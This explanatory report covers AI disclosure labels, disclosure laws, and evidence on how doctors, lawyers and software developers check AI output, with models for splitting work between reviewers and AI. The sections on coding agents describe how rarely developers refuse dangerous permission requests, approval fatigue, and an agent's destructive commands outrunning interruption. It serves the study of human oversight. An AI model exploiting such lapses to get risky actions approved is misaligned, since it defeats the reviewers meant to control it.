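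Suppose a consultant would lose 10 points of a client's trust by disclosing AI use, 30 points if the client discovered undisclosed use, and none if it went undetected. If $q$ is the chance of discovery, a consultant who stays silent can expect to lose $30q$ points on average, which is less than 10 whenever $q$ is below one third.

People who don't disclose their use of AI may be unlikely to be found out from the writing alone. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, to judge summaries of machine-learning papers. The participants were confident in their guesses, but they couldn't reliably tell whether a summary was written by a person, written by an AI model, or drafted by a person and edited by a model. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small and dated from 2024, so text from newer models is probably at least as hard to spot.

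Readers' guesses about whether AI had been used affected how they rated a summary's clarity and credibility. An author who discloses AI use can therefore lose trust, while one who doesn't disclose it may not, and one who never used AI can be penalised because readers suspect it. Even so, summaries that a person had written and a model had edited got the best ratings overall.

LeeYouk interviewed a creator of financial content who used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and didn't disclose it. The creator considered these edits minor and feared that viewers would take an AI label to mean that AI had made the whole post. When the same label covers minor edits and fabricated photographs, creators who use AI carefully have a reason to avoid it.

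### Does more detail help?

A more detailed label could fix this misunderstanding, but it can also lower trust further. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. In two later sessions, 16 people saw a one-line disclosure on each article, and 18 saw a paragraph on what the AI had done, how editors had reviewed the article and where to report errors.

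| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Asked to see the source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust, and only for lifestyle articles. Subscriptions fell most clearly when articles largely written by AI carried a detailed disclosure, where 22% would subscribe. Yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed version. Many of those who preferred the one-line version wanted to be able to click for more, which may be a sensible compromise.

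Participants requested more sources after seeing either kind of label, but this may not reflect better verification. They gave interest in the topic as a reason for these requests more often than trust, and the source they were shown was only a news organisation's logo and a headline. Sessions without a disclosure always came first, so people may also have requested more sources later because they wanted to try the feature or use up their allowance.

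The experiment also shows how easily readers miss a label. The researchers told their 40 recruits to read the disclosure before each article. Six later said they hadn't noticed or read it in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them from the results. Ordinary readers, who aren't told to look, will probably miss labels more often.

### Does lower trust mean better judgement?

An AI label doesn't show whether a statement is true. It improves a reader's judgement only if labelled content is more likely to be wrong than unlabelled content and the reader lowers their trust by about the right amount.

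Suppose a company has 50 reports labelled as AI-written and 50 that people wrote, with five wrong figures in each group. A manager who checks only the labelled reports can find at most half of the errors. If the AI reports instead contain two errors and the others contain eight, the label would lead the manager to check the more accurate group and find at most two of the ten errors.

Readers seem to use labels as a rough guide to truth, even though whether a picture is AI-generated doesn't determine whether the claim it illustrates is true. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and others on claims illustrated with pictures. Labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether those were false or true. The labels also made people more willing to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made pictures.

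A label's wording can reduce this problem. LeeYouk also cites work by Chloe Wittenberg and others that compared labels saying how content was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. A program can add "made with AI" automatically, but somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading before adding a warning.

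Unlabelled content gains even more undeserved credibility if many AI images never get a label. In an audit that LeeYouk cites, Rijsbosch and others uploaded content with standard hidden markers of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of it received a label. Of the deepfakes that experts had identified in areas such as elections, only 33% had a label.

If one picture in ten is a deepfake, and platforms label a third of the deepfakes and no genuine pictures, about 7% of the unlabelled pictures are still deepfakes. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a picture is fake only from 10% to about 7%. A viewer who takes a missing label as proof that a picture is real would be worse off than one who didn't know about AI labels.

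### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left this date in place for most of Article 50. It gave suppliers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The main duties for generative AI are:

- Suppliers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious.
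- Suppliers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.
- Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Obviously artistic or satirical work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it.
- Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

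These duties concern AI labels. Article 50 doesn't require a general warning that AI can make mistakes, and an employee can send a manager an AI-written contract summary without labelling it.

California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2026, sets similar rules for pictures, video and audio. It requires large providers of generative systems to embed a hidden marker in such content and to offer users a visible label. Users who fear the trust penalty can decline the visible label, but software can still check for the hidden marker. This raises the chance that others will discover the use of AI, although LeeYouk points out that screenshots and platforms often strip such markers.

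Another California law, AB 3030, has applied to health providers since January 2025. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human member of staff. Unlike a warning that AI "can make mistakes", the instructions give patients who doubt a message a way to ask a person about it.

The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Like the EU's exemption for published text, this exception is based on the assumption that human review makes the label unnecessary. A doctor who skims forty AI-written messages between appointments could send all of them without a notice, even if one gave the wrong dose.

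## How well do professionals check AI output at work?

Experienced professionals usually catch more AI errors than beginners, but can still miss many. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have given doctors wrong advice on purpose. Court records contain many failures by lawyers and others but can't show how common they are. In software, logs and surveys show that people approve most of what an AI agent asks to do, often without looking closely.

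### Doctors who get wrong advice

In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when an AI suggestion was wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

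| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience made a difference only when it was wrong. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71% of the last 40 mammograms right, and the inexperienced ones about 62%. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would get 70% right.

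These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the review warns against applying the numbers directly to practice.

Experience protected people better in some other studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in arteries). When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

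*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among trainee radiologists. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while trainees who had completed a placement in breast imaging did about as well as before. The early-stage trainees' errors were partly due to a lack of skill, since even with a correct AI estimate they chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases.

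Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which practising physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred more to the wrong advice.

Dratsch's experts may have done worse than these others because of the type of judgement they had to make. An expert can often see whether a bulge on an artery is an aneurysm, but neighbouring BI-RADS categories differ by degree, so a wrong suggestion may seem reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

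Training in how AI fails is another possible protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of doctors with such training, run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, including how to spot errors, according to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx. They then worked through six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the others.

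The trial shows that training doesn't fully protect doctors, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so the 12-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice.

A larger trial by the same group found that showing doctors estimates of the AI's reliability did help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For these doctors, each recommendation came with a percentage and a traffic-light colour, based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. This group scored significantly higher than doctors who saw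 the recommendations alone.

The traffic light gives a confidence signal for each answer, so it could direct doctors' attention to the doubtful cases. The trial can't separate its effect from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect those more easily than errors ChatGPT makes on its own, because they might make the same mistakes.

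### Do doctors lose skill when AI becomes routine?

Doctors may also come to depend on a system that works well, and do worse when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres switched the system on or off depending on the date.

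The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had done more than 2,000 in their career. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

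Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less focused and motivated without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, which could mean they were waiting for the system to mark something.

But the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382 between periods of about the same length. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. In Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months.

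Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The kind of patients may therefore have changed along with the workload. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, and part of those drops could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

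The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, also below the 28.4% before its introduction. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so if doctors had only lost unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been higher. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Another explanation, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because using AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided work.

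van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and can put more attention into others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This becomes dangerous if nobody can do the old task when the tool is missing or wrong. The letter recommends regular periods of work with AI off and separate measurements of doctors' performance with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the effect still needed confirmation.

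A later trial in Norway found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
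|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically clear. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors who will soon have AI again may search less actively without it, and this habit could disappear once the AI is permanently removed.

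The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The confidence interval for this group is also wide enough to include a drop from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during their roughly two years in the study, which could have hidden a loss. Together, the two studies are weak evidence of lasting deskilling and leave open whether AI makes doctors less attentive while they regularly use it.

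### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can easily catch one serious type of AI error, the citation of a nonexistent case, by looking up the case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023, a passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the citations, the lawyers stood by them without having checked any source other than ChatGPT, and submitted copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also generated.

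Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects legal cases involving AI hallucinations in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. It grew by about five cases a day between those last two dates.

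These numbers can't be converted into an error rate because nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted filings. If 2,000 court filings contained invented citations, that would be 1% of 200,000 AI-assisted filings but only 0.01% of 20 million. The growing total of filings with invented citations could reflect more use of AI, more checking by judges, more complete reporting or less careful lawyers.

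The database also leaves out fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, because it mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Not all the entries concern professionals, since many people who represent themselves in court also use AI.

Invented cases are probably overrepresented among the errors courts catch, because they are easy to prove. A wrong description of a real decision is harder to spot, since somebody has to read the decision. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven misrepresented decisions in addition to the invented ones.

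Even leading legal research tools produced false content at rates of 17% to 33% on test questions, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These tools retrieve documents before they answer, so a lawyer may assume that every citation is real. The rates do not measure how often lawyers miss the errors, and newer versions of the tools may do better.

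### What developers approve

Software developers often supervise an AI system while it is working. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and takes actions such as running commands, reading files and changing settings. It may ask the developer to approve each action before taking it.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Plans are easier to judge because users know what they asked for, and plans come up less often than requests to run commands. But some users must reject plans simply because they have changed their minds.

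Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

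The testers worked in a special environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Even so, developers' refusal rate would have to be several times higher than the testers' for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

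Many Claude Code users stop reviewing permission requests individually. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had created a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

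This measure counts someone who approves web access quickly but studies every other request, so it may make developers look less careful than they are. The shares for single actions are lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The figures also come from developers' own reports, which may be too favourable.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers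 did.

Developers who inspected "diffs", which show which lines of code changed, were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possibility is that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

### Why frequent requests become routine

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. Fatigue may partly explain why people approve requests without reading them, but doing so can also be a sensible response to each request taken alone.

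Suppose it takes 30 cents' worth of a developer's time to read an agent's approval request properly, one request in 10,000 would cause $1,000 of damage, and reading always reveals the danger. The expected loss from approving a request unread is 10 cents, so reading it costs more than it saves. If the agent requested approval for only the riskiest 1% of actions, and these included all the dangerous ones, one request in 100 would be dangerous. The expected loss would rise to $10, and the developer would have a good reason to read every request.

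Developers who see many harmless approval requests can also stop paying close attention to them, as people can with constant disclaimers. A dangerous command looks much like the others, so the developer may press "approve" before noticing the difference.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People who approve fewer of an agent's actions can still supervise it closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people used its agents in late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

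A new user who approves each of a coding agent's 40 steps has little need to interrupt, because the agent already stops at every step. An experienced user may let the agent work, watch it, and stop it when it starts rewriting the wrong part of the program. That one interruption could be more useful than 40 approvals, because the user has spotted a problem.

The logs don't record whether the interruptions came at the right moments or how many errors users missed. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and users who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before 750 sessions. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's analysis, 32% of interruptions added missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

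Wu's survey also suggests that developers mostly interrupt an agent to correct the direction of its work. They said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A command that deletes a database can finish before anyone watching has time to react, so interruption is a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone.

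Developers in the survey who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. The survey is weaker evidence of what people do than Anthropic's logs, but it covers agents from several companies and includes questions about actions that logs of interruptions don't capture.

Agents can also stop to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions can bring a person in at a useful moment, but only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, so an agent that is confident but wrong will continue without asking.

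Developers seem to prefer that an AI agent check in with them at a few well-chosen points. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. This preference makes sense for software because developers can run tests and reverse many changes. A doctor or lawyer often needs to repeat much of the work to find out whether the output is right.

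### Rare errors and long sessions

Attention declines over time, as Bainbridge described in plant operators, and the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern. But people also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they aren't tired.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People gave up searching sooner when tools were rare, though the tools were no harder to see.

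If reviewers responded to AI errors in the same way, a more accurate system would make fewer errors, but reviewers would miss a larger share of them. If a system makes 50 errors in 100 documents, a reviewer who misses 7% of them lets three or four through. If a more accurate system makes one error in 100 documents and the reviewer's miss rate is 30%, an average of 0.3 errors get through. A company is much better off with the second system, but would be wrong to assume that its reviewer still catches 93% of errors.

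Ignoring a slight doubt can be reasonable when errors are rare. In signal detection theory, if missing an error and overriding a right answer do equal harm, the evidence needed to override an answer depends on how often answers are right. When 80 in 100 are right, the evidence must be at least 4 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. When 99 in 100 are right, it must be 99 times as likely. The threshold is much lower where a missed error would do great harm, so a habit that suits routine emails could be dangerous when the same person reviews drug doses.

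An AI system can also change how often people see problems. Some hospitals might use AI to sort mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer before radiologists read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists given a pile with more cancers than usual may unconsciously change how readily they report cancer. By the same reasoning, a radiologist reading the low-risk pile could become less likely to spot the few cancers the AI put there by mistake.

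### Too much to read, too little practice

Paying attention isn't enough if there is too much output to check. In Wu's survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across many files.

Suppose a developer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour, and an agent writes 3,000 lines in a morning. Reading it all carefully would take ten hours, so a developer with two hours can either read a fifth of it carefully or skim all of it. The approval may look the same either way, so a manager who sees only the approval can't tell how carefully the developer read the code.

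In the survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Writing code makes a developer think about each part of it, whereas someone who only reviews it has to work out the reasons for each part afterwards and may have nobody to ask.

Over months, this could weaken the knowledge that review depends on. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 developers worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review. The survey did not measure whether developers had lost skill, but the two problems could reinforce each other. A developer who understands less of a program will find it harder to notice a subtle bug in the next change, and may rely on the agent's explanation instead.

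*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that some developers handed much of the review to other agents but kept some supervision themselves to maintain their own understanding. This resembles the periods without AI that van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors, except that developers can practise while checking real output.

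## How should work be divided between reviewers and automated systems?

Human review helps most with cases that an AI system often gets wrong and a reviewer can correct. If the system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors but introduces errors into 1% of its correct outputs barely changes overall accuracy. A company can therefore get better results if people carefully check a few well-chosen outputs than if someone approves everything.

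### Does a reviewer improve the result?

Let $p$ be the system's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)f$$

where $p(1-c)$ is the errors that the reviewer misses and $(1-p)f$ is the errors that the reviewer introduces.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 50% of the system's errors ($c$) and introduces errors into 1% of its correct outputs ($f$). If the system is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 5.9%. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, review cuts it only to 1.98%, because the reviewer removes one percentage point of errors and adds 0.98.

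Review reduces errors only if

$$pc > (1-p)f$$

which is the same as $p > f/(c+f)$. For this reviewer the break-even point is an error rate of about 1.96%. If the supplier improves the system until it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 1.2%.

In practice, human reviewers can make more errors than the AI would alone. In the used-car experiment, people who saw only the AI's overall verdict were wrong 38% of the time, while the AI was wrong 25% of the time.

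The formula treats $c$ and $f$ as fixed, but both can change with the system. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which lowers $c$. Reviewers may also stop changing the system's output at all, which lowers both to zero. A company can't take these values from a published experiment, so it has to measure them on its own reviewers, for example by planting errors in the output they check.

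Review also has to be worth its cost, including the harm from needless changes. If a missed error costs $L$, a needless change costs $W$ and reviewing one item costs $k$, review is worthwhile when

$$pcL > (1-p)fW + k$$

If the reviewer from the example checks a system that is wrong 2% of the time, whether a $2 check is worthwhile depends on how much mistakes cost. For a minor clause where an uncorrected error or a needless change would cost $50, correcting errors saves an average of 50 cents per check and needless changes cost an average of 49 cents. The check therefore loses an average of $1.99.

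A missed error in the notice period costs $30,000, so corrections save an average of $300. If needless changes are as harmful as missed errors, they cost an average of $294, which leaves $4 after paying for the check. But a manager who wrongly lengthens a notice period only makes the company give notice too early. If that costs $100, needless changes cost about $1 on average, and the check is worth almost $300. The company could therefore let one reviewer lengthen a notice period but ask for a second review before anyone shortens one.

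### Do people and AI do better together?

Complementarity, where a person and a system together do better than either would alone, is less common than the popularity of human review suggests. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the system alone.

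Hedges' $g$ expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. Adding the AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

Combining people and AI reduced performance on decision tasks, but results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. One likely reason is that a person answering a yes-or-no question has to pick one answer and may get it wrong, while someone writing a report can keep the AI's structure, replace two of its paragraphs and add a fact that the AI didn't have.

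Comparing a reviewer and a system working together with whichever performs better alone is a demanding standard. A company often doesn't know in advance which will be better, and sometimes the law or its customers require a person to decide. Still, a company that adds a reviewer to a strong system should compare the combined result with that of the system alone, because the combination will almost always look good compared with an unaided employee.

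Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract data. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI were 0.53 ahead of people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, combinations were 0.35 behind whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Better AI hasn't closed this gap, though it may not have widened it either, since the confidence intervals of the old and new shortfalls overlap.

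Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. Those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each step of the automated process. They included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models were probably a year or more behind the best ones.

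*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) helps explain why combining two opinions is hard. It considers fixed rules that turn two parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. It proves that, even if both parties are well calibrated, any such rule will do worse than the weaker party in some situations unless it essentially always defers to the same party. The exception is a rule that lets one party overrule the other only in obvious cases, and even very high confidence doesn't by itself make a case obvious.

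The theorem is about guarantees, so in a particular job, a reviewer and an AI system may still do better together than either would alone. A company that knows where its system fails can write a better rule than a general instruction to "use the AI and your own judgement", which doesn't guarantee a better result than relying on just one of them.

### Ways to divide the work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale with ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer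 acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to people.

With this separation, the company could let an AI system find and extract clauses for the contract summary with little supervision, while keeping the decision to cancel at level 4. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They would judge a design first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills. Then they would consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

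In practice, most companies choose among four arrangements, or mix them:

- **The AI advises.** A person does the task and sees the AI's recommendation. This suits work that people do better than the AI, but saves little time.
- **The AI drafts and a person approves.** This is quick, but the reviewer sees a finished product and may approve it from habit.
- **The AI handles routine cases and passes on the rest.** People spend their time on the doubtful cases, while the AI's confident errors go through unread.
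- **A person audits a sample.** The audit measures how often the system is wrong, but corrects only the errors that happen to be in the sample.

Suppose a company has 1,000 contract clauses, and its AI system gets 20 of them wrong. The system marks 100 clauses as doubtful, including 16 of the 20 errors. The reviewer again corrects half of the errors and changes 1% of the right answers to wrong ones.

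| Arrangement | Clauses a person checks | Wrong clauses at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 20 |
| Person approves every clause | 1,000 | 19.8 |
| Person checks the doubtful clauses | 100 | 12.8 |
| Person audits 100 random clauses | 100 | about 20 |

Checking only the tenth of clauses that the system marks as doubtful removes far more errors than checking all of them, because the reviewer wrongly changes fewer correct clauses. The reviewer also has more time for each clause. If the extra time raises the share of errors corrected from 50% to 80%, eight wrong clauses remain. These gains depend on the system marking the clauses that are likely to be wrong. If it marked clauses at random, checking them would do no more good than the audit.

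Four errors are in the 900 clauses that nobody reads, and only auditing a sample of them can show whether that number is rising. The sample has to be large. If an auditor who misses nothing finds two errors in 100 clauses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Finding none in 300 would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

### Evidence from radiologists and fact-checkers

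Two experiments by overlapping groups of economists compared splitting cases between people and AI with having them work on each case together. In one, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each reading against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

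The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. Their performance improved when the predictions were confident and worsened when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their readings.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

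A person can give an AI's evidence too little weight in general and still adjust too much in response to it in a particular case. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist looks at a faint shadow and estimates the chance at 40%. The AI also estimates 40%, because of the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. Someone who gave both estimates full weight as independent evidence would go up to 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own view, the radiologist would end up at about 53%.

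The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray for one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung. They assumed a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If missing the finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Whatever a miss costs, radiologists with AI help should decide few cases unless they learn to combine the evidence better.

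The fact-checking experiment used a language model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to classify statements as true or false with help from GPT-4o. Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and $V(x)$ the share of such statements that people classify correctly when they see $x$. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, its own accuracy is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$, so the AI should decide alone whenever

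$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

For example, when an AI with accurate confidence scores reports 95% confidence and reviewers who see that score are right 88% of the time, leaving the decision to them adds seven errors per 100 statements. When it reports 60% and reviewers are right 70% of the time, the reviewers should decide.

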